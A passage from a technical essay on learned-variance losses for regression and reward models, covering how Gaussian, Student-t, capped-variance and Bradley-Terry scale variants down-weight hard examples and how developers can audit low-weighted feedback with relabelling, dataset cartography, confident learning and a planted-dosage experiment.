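The Gaussian loss already penalizes variance through its logarithm, but that penalty grows too slowly to keep hard examples influential. A developer can add a penalty on extreme variances, which in Bayesian terms is a prior. With an extra term of ½(log v)², for example, the best variance for a residual of 2 falls from 4 to about 1.8, and the best variance for a residual of 0.1 rises from 0.01 to about 0.6. The pull on the prediction, which is the residual divided by the variance, becomes about 1.1 for the hard example and 0.16 for the easy one, so the hard example again has more influence. When the spread is real noise, the added penalty makes the model underestimate it and gives noisy labels too much influence.

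The choice of prior on the variance matters a great deal. Seitzer and colleagues tested four versions of an earlier method that uses such priors. On ObjectSlide, one version had an error of 0.0039, the lowest of any loss they tried, while another had an error of 0.0280, worse than the plain likelihood loss. The most accurate version had by far the worst likelihood of the four. On the robot arm, all four improved on the plain likelihood loss, but none beat squared error.

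Researchers also often replace the bell curve with a Student-t distribution, which allows for more extreme values. In the version that Detlefsen and colleagues use, the network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, that describe a range of plausible variances. The pull on the prediction is

pull = (2a + 1)|r| / (2b + r²)

If a and b are both fixed at 1, the pull is 0.15 at a residual of 0.1, 1.0 at a residual of 2 and 0.29 at a residual of 10. The weaker pull at large residuals limits the influence of individual outliers, including a wrong label among similar correct ones. An input-dependent variance can't single out such a label. A correct label that is equally far from the model's prediction would be discounted just as much.

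When the network learns b, the protection for hard groups disappears. For a given residual, the loss is lowest at b = a·r², and substituting this into the formula gives a pull of 1/|r|, the same as with the Gaussian loss. Seitzer and colleagues' experiments fit this derivation. The Student-t loss was best or tied for best in likelihood on 10 of the 12 UCI datasets, but it was best or tied for best in prediction error on only five, the same number as the plain Gaussian loss. Its error on ObjectSlide was 0.0155, still more than twice that of squared error.

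Capping the variance v is easier to reason about. If v must stay between 0.25 and 4, no example can have more than 16 times the weight of another. The pulls at residuals of 0.1 and 2 are then 0.4 and 0.5. Beyond a residual of 2, the variance cannot rise further, so the pull grows with the residual again and reaches 2.5 at a residual of 10. The developer has to choose limits that suit the units of the labels, and labels whose true noise variance exceeds the cap get too much weight.

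Classifiers can also lower their loss by reporting low confidence, even if they don't predict a variance. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, add a confidence output s, between 0 and 1, and use it during training to mix the network's prediction with the correct answer. If the network gives the correct class a probability of p, the loss uses s·p + (1 − s) instead, so lowering s reduces the loss. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that without a further penalty, s could fall to 0 and the mixture would always copy the label. The penalty is −λ log s, where λ controls how strongly low confidence is penalized.

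Under this formula, a penalty may do little to preserve the gradient from hard examples. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1. Without hints, the loss is 2.30. With the best choice of s, about 0.10, the loss falls to 0.32, including the penalty, and the gradient for the correct class's score falls from 0.9 to 0.01. Raising λ tenfold, to 1, brings the gradient back only to 0.1. In general, once s reaches its best value for a hard example, the gradient is λ·p, so it shrinks as the prediction gets worse.

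DeVries and Taylor control the strength of the penalty by setting a budget for its average value. In a small artificial test with a budget of 0.3, confidence was low where the two classes mixed and high where only one class occurred. When they added noise without changing the budget, the lowest confidence values rose, and they suggest that noisier data may need a larger budget. Such a budget limits the total amount of hinting but not which examples receive it, so hard dosage cases could use it up as easily as disputes over tone.

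### Adapting the remedies to comparisons

Reward models trained on comparisons need a different correction because they divide the margin m by a scale s inside the Bradley-Terry formula. The derivation below starts from that formula, but the experiments above don't test it because they used regression or ordinary classification.

The nearest equivalent of a beta of 1 is to multiply the loss by a stop-gradient copy of the scale:

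loss = stop(s) × log(1 + e^(−m/s))

The pull on the margin changes from σ(−m/s)/s to σ(−m/s). The division by s outside the function has gone, but the one inside remains, so a large scale still flattens the predicted probability towards 50%. A fuller separation trains the margin on the plain Bradley-Terry loss and fits the scale with the margin held constant:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^(−stop(m)/s))

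As in the faithful method, the scale's gradient would also have to stop before the shared features. For a misranked pair with a margin of −3, the pulls are:

| Scale | Ordinary learned scale | Loss multiplied by the scale | Separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the loss by the scale s removes most of the discount, because a misranked pair keeps a pull of at least 0.5 however large s becomes. In the earlier example, where all margins have size 1, a misranked pair in the cluster ranked 90% correctly had 18 times the pull of one in the cluster ranked 55% correctly. With the multiplied loss, a misranked pair's pull at the best scale equals the share of pairs ranked correctly, so the two pulls are 0.90 and 0.55, a ratio of about 1.6.

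As a side effect, the flattening increases the pull of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At a margin of 3 and a scale of 10, the pull is 0.43, compared with 0.05 under plain Bradley-Terry training, so training would keep widening margins that are already wide enough. Noisy comparisons also regain their influence. At a scale of 10, a pair decided by a coin toss, with a margin near zero, has a pull of about 0.5 instead of 0.05.

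The multiplication also doesn't limit the scale, which can still grow indefinitely in a cluster that the model ranks no better than chance. Comparisons still don't determine the scale's units. The developer would still need limits like those in UNM-DPO, or extra information such as anchor labels. With separate losses, the plain Bradley-Terry term fixes the units of the margins, and a scale that grew without limit would spoil the uncertainty estimate without weakening the feedback. The same algebra applies to DPO with a learned scale if m is replaced by the margin minus the required lead.

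## Auditing the feedback that received little weight

Which loss to use depends on whether the model has been discounting hard feedback or noise. A developer can audit this by having people check the labels of the examples with the lowest weights and testing whether discounting those examples made the model worse.

### The audit, step by step

1. Record each example's effective weight whenever the model trains on it. Under the Gaussian likelihood loss, this is one over the variance. In a comparison model, a suitable measure is the pair's pull divided by the pull it would have at the same margin with a scale of 1. The scale alone isn't enough. At a scale of 10, a misranked pair with a margin of −3 keeps 6% of its ordinary pull, while a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 3 keeps 90%. Divide each weight by the current average, because a variance that rises everywhere changes only the step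 size. If training makes a single pass, also score a fixed sample of examples at regular intervals to see whether low weights recover.

2. Group the examples by topic, annotator, rarity and safety relevance, and compare each group's share of the weight with its share of the examples. The groups should come from the prompts and the annotation records. A model that can't tell right doses from wrong ones won't sort them into separate groups either.

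3. Inspect a sample of the lowest-weighted examples in each group, mixed with examples of ordinary weight so that reviewers don't know which are which. If 20% of the low-weighted labels look wrong, that means little until the developer knows the figure for the rest.

4. Collect fresh labels for both samples from several qualified people who work independently and can't see the original label. Their agreement separates noisy labels from consistent ones.

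5. Retrain with equal weights from the same starting point, on the same data in the same order, and compare errors by group on held-out examples with fresh labels. If the error in a low-weighted group falls, the learned weights were costing accuracy there. If errors rise, the discount was useful. Several random seeds are necessary, because small groups give unstable results.

The first two steps take almost no extra work, since the model already computes the variances during training. The last two take a lot of work, so the developer needs a good way to choose which groups to check.

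### Why one summary number misleads

A common summary of unequal weights is the effective sample size, which uses the same formula as IV-RL's effective batch size but covers the whole dataset. Suppose 900 pairs have a weight of 1 and 100 dosage pairs have a weight of 0.05. The weights sum to 905 and their squares to 900.25, so the effective sample size is 905²/900.25, or about 910 out of 1,000. This is a reduction of only 9%, even though the dosage pairs, a tenth of the data, hold just 0.55% of the total weight (5/905).

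The number would also fall only from 910 to 900 if the dosage pairs lost all their weight. Computing it within the dosage group doesn't reveal the neglect either, because 100 equal weights give 100 whether they are all 1 or all 0.05. And the number would still be about 910 if no topic were neglected and the weights varied at random with a standard deviation of 31% of their average.

Recording a group's share of the total pull is also useful. Suppose that, under equal weights, each dosage pair has a pull of 0.5 and each of the other pairs, which the model has mostly learned, has a pull of 0.05. The dosage pairs would then supply 53% of the total pull under equal weights, but only 5% under the learned weights.

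### Maps of training

Several tools can help choose which labels to check. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) train a classifier for several passes and record the probability it gives each example's label after each pass. They call the average of these probabilities "confidence" and their standard deviation "variability". Examples with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous".

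To test whether hard-to-learn examples are mislabelled, "Dataset Cartography" flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of commonsense questions about what a sentence refers to. After retraining, the flipped examples had lower confidence, and a simple classifier that used only confidence separated them perfectly from clean ones. However, the flipped examples all came from the easy region, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier can tell mislabelled examples from difficult ones with correct labels.

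Results on the original labels were less clear-cut. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the examples that the classifier flagged were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. The remaining flagged examples, 33% in WinoGrande and 24% in SNLI, were clear and correctly labelled, and automatically discounting everything flagged would discount them too.

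Hard examples can also be the most useful. Models trained on the hardest third of WinoGrande reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 69.4% for the third with the highest confidence. On a related test from another source, models trained on the hardest third scored slightly higher (87.2%) than those trained on the whole dataset (86.0%). Some easy examples were still necessary. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17%, it did no better than guessing, but it learned once they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

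Preference data gave a different result. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) sorted preference pairs by the average and variance of their loss over several passes, then trained reward models on different subsets. On prompts about harmlessness, the policy trained with the low-loss subset's reward model beat the reference answers 64.3% of the time. The win rate was 40.3% with all the data, 34.0% with the consistently high-loss pairs and 23.3% with the ambiguous pairs. The high-loss pairs therefore seem to have done more harm than good. But the comparison doesn't separate wrong labels from hard but correct ones, since both may have high losses.

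The same work also shows the danger of letting a model filter its own training data. With 40% of the training labels flipped, a reward model that filtered out pairs by its own loss scored 67.6% on RewardBench, compared with 74.4% when two reward models selected pairs for each other, starting with the easier ones. The work attributes this gap to confirmation bias, in which a model keeps the pairs that fit its current errors. A learned variance has a similar weakness, because the model's own errors set the weights. An audit should therefore not rely only on the losses of the model under review.

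*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses votes from several reward models to measure how strong each preference is. These votes can help rank pairs for review.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a method for estimating which labels in a classification dataset are wrong. The method judges each example using predictions from a model that did not train on it, so memorisation can't hide an error. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model gives that class on examples labelled with it. If an example's probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold, the method counts the label as a likely error.

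Suppose the threshold for "good" is 0.8, and a fluent answer with a wrong dose is correctly labeled "bad". A model that can't check doses might give "good" a probability of 0.85. Confident learning would then flag the correct label as an error and suggest "good" instead. If the model gave "good" a probability of only 0.5, confident learning would not flag the label.

The method also assumes that the chance of mislabelling depends only on the true class. In medical feedback, annotators probably miss subtle dosage errors more often than obvious ones, which breaks this assumption.

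Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people check the flagged labels in ten standard test sets. Five workers judged each example, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, only 51% of the flagged labels were errors. The share ranged from 15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90% in AudioSet, a set of sound recordings. Some of the correct labels belonged to unusual images, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors flagged by confident learning in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, didn't match those that people recognised.

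A flag from confident learning is therefore a reason to collect fresh labels, not to delete the example. Even fresh labels can be wrong, since in a few cases all five workers agreed on a mistaken correction.

### Influence and agreement between annotators

Influence methods estimate how much training on one example would change a model's performance on others. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide which of a policy's answers to relabel. It first keeps the half of the answers on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, so high uncertainty leads to more feedback instead of less. From these, it keeps the half whose training updates point most nearly in the direction that would improve performance on a validation set. GPT-4 or people then rate the remaining quarter from 1 to 5, and the reward models train on the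 new ratings with squared error.

The method selects new answers from the policy, so it doesn't test whether existing human labels are wrong. A developer could adapt it by ranking low-weighted training examples by their estimated influence on a validation set of safety questions and sending the top ones to experts. The influence score compares the directions of the updates, not their sizes, so a large learned variance shouldn't by itself push an example far down the ranking. But if every model in the ensemble makes the same dosage mistake, the first step would drop the affected answers.

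Khorasani and colleagues, who developed UNM-DPO, ran an agreement check that is closer to an audit of labels. They used pairs from HelpSteer3 with at least three annotators and held out one annotator's judgement at a time. If the other annotators all preferred the same answer, the researchers averaged the strength of those preferences and checked whether the held-out annotator agreed.

| Average strength of the other judgements | Held-out judgements | Agreement |
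|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Strong preferences are therefore highly reproducible, at least when the other annotators agree. Stronger preferences can raise UNM-DPO's learned scale, so the method could give less weight to some of the most reliable labels.

The check doesn't show whether that happened, because it sorted judgements by strength and not by learned scale. The developer could use the same procedure to test the scale directly, by sorting pairs by their weight and comparing the held-out agreement in the lowest and highest groups. The test would work better without the requirement that the other annotators agree, since that excludes most of the noisy pairs. If agreement were as high among low-weighted pairs as among the rest, the scale would be measuring something other than annotator noise.

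### Evidence that difficult pairs do harm

Restoring the weight of hard examples does not always help, even if their labels are right. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that overly difficult examples damage DPO training because they exceed the model's capacity. To measure difficulty, they trained six models on random halves of the data and averaged each example's loss under the three that had not trained on it. They then trained new policies on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama model.

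They also tested whether wrong labels caused the decline in performance. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset did not prevent it. This shows that most of those labels were not reversed, but it doesn't rule out noise. If a quarter of them were wrong, flipping them all would correct that quarter and corrupt the rest. If the labels were effectively random, they would still be random after flipping.

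Comparing model sizes gives better evidence for the capacity explanation. A 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and a 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. Random labels shouldn't become useful to a larger model, so some of the extra pairs that helped the larger model were probably correct and learnable. Gao and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained less from a difficulty ranking made by a 3-billion-parameter model than from its own. An audit should therefore measure difficulty with a model similar to the one trained on the feedback.

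The choice of loss may explain part of the harm. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found that DPO did worse when trained on pairs whose answers had similar ratings. On such pairs, DPO can lower the probability of both answers, including the preferred one. When they trained the policy to imitate the preferred answer instead, the same pairs improved its performance. This improvement doesn't show that the comparisons were informative, because imitating either of two almost equally good answers may help. The fall in both probabilities also doesn't carry over directly to a separate reward model, which scores answers without generating them.

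Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did nearly the reverse of Gao and colleagues. They used an existing aligned model to sort pairs by the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps, including pairs that the model ranked wrongly. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained on all the data, followed by that of models trained on this hardest tenth.

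| Training data | Total | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.1% → 70.6% | 79.1% → 80.6% | 56.2% → 55.3% |
| Skywork | 78.1% → 75.9% | 80.1% → 84.5% | 83.5% → 61.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% → 73.3% | 74.2% → 76.3% | 70.6% → 69.0% |
| RLHFlow | 75.6% → 75.2% | 80.8% → 82.2% | 77.2% → 69.9% |

Training on the hardest tenth of pairs gave overall accuracy 1.3 to 4 points higher than training on a random tenth, so these pairs were more useful than average. But compared with training on the full data, accuracy rose on safety and fell on reasoning in all four cases. On Skywork, overall accuracy fell by only 2 points, while reasoning accuracy fell by 22. The effect of hard examples depends on the topic, so an audit should compare errors by group.

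The two findings are hard to reconcile because both studies include DPO training on UltraFeedback and use closely related measures of difficulty. But the base models, the models used for ranking and the amount of training data differed. Neither team had people relabel the hard pairs, so we don't know what share of their labels are noise.

### Useful difficulty or too little capacity

Fresh labels show whether the feedback is consistent. To find out whether the model can learn from it, the developer can retrain the same model with every example weighted equally, then train a larger one. Testing both on new examples from the group keeps memorised labels from counting as learning.

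| Fresh labels | Same model, equal weights | Larger model, equal weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the original | Improves | Improves | Useful difficulty that the weights suppressed |
| Agree with the original | No improvement | Improves | Beyond the smaller model's capacity |
| Agree with the original | No improvement | No improvement | Too few examples, or missing information |
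| Agree on the opposite | – | – | Mislabelling |
| Split | – | – | Noise or real disagreement |

For the third row, the developer can add more examples of the same kind or check what the experts saw. If the experts saw a patient's weight but the model's input left it out, no amount of training would let the model check a dose that depends on weight.

If the examples are beyond the reward model's capacity, weighting them equally may worsen its predictions for other groups without improving them for this one. Leaving the examples out can then be reasonable, but the reward model still can't score such answers accurately. The developer needs a larger model or a human reviewer for them, and shouldn't train the policy on the reward model's scores for these answers.

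### A planted test

An audit of real data depends on new labels, which can be wrong. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by planting examples whose correct labels are known. Earlier tests planted examples with reversed labels but not hard examples with correct labels.

The hard pairs could be about a family of invented drugs. Each prompt gives a patient's weight and a rule for the dose, and the experimenter always labels the answer with the right dose as better. The random pairs look the same but are about a second family of drugs, and the experimenter picks each label by coin toss. The different drug names let the variance output differ between the two groups. Swapping the families between runs would show whether the names affect the results.

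Before the main run, the experimenter trains the model briefly on ordinary feedback and measures the margins of all the planted pairs. They select equal numbers of pairs from each family, matched by margin, so the two groups start with the same residuals. They must also confirm that the model can learn the dosing rule in the planned amount of training when all pairs have equal weight. If it can't, the hard pairs are beyond its capacity and the experiment can't test the effect of down-weighting.

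The experiment mainly compares a reward model trained with equal weights to one trained with learned weights. A third reward model should be trained with the recorded learned weights shuffled among the examples. Shuffling keeps the spread of the weights but breaks their connection with difficulty, so the third model shows whether smaller or less even training steps alone explain a difference between the first two. The experimenter then uses each reward model to train a policy and counts how often the policy gives the right dose for new patients.

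| Measurement | If learned weights suppress hard feedback | If they mainly filter noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | Stays high for both groups | Falls for the hard pairs and stays high for the random ones |
| Accuracy on new hard pairs | Lower than with equal weights | As high or higher |
| Policy's doses | More errors than with equal weights | As few errors or fewer |

If each model scores near 80% on 1,000 new hard pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points. A 5-point gap between models would therefore be too large to attribute to the choice of test pairs, but the experimenter would still need several training runs to rule out differences between seeds as the cause.

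Training length should also vary, to show whether the weights prevent learning or only delay it. If accuracy on the hard pairs is lower but the policy's doses are just as good, the fault is in the reward model and the fifth premise fails in this setting.
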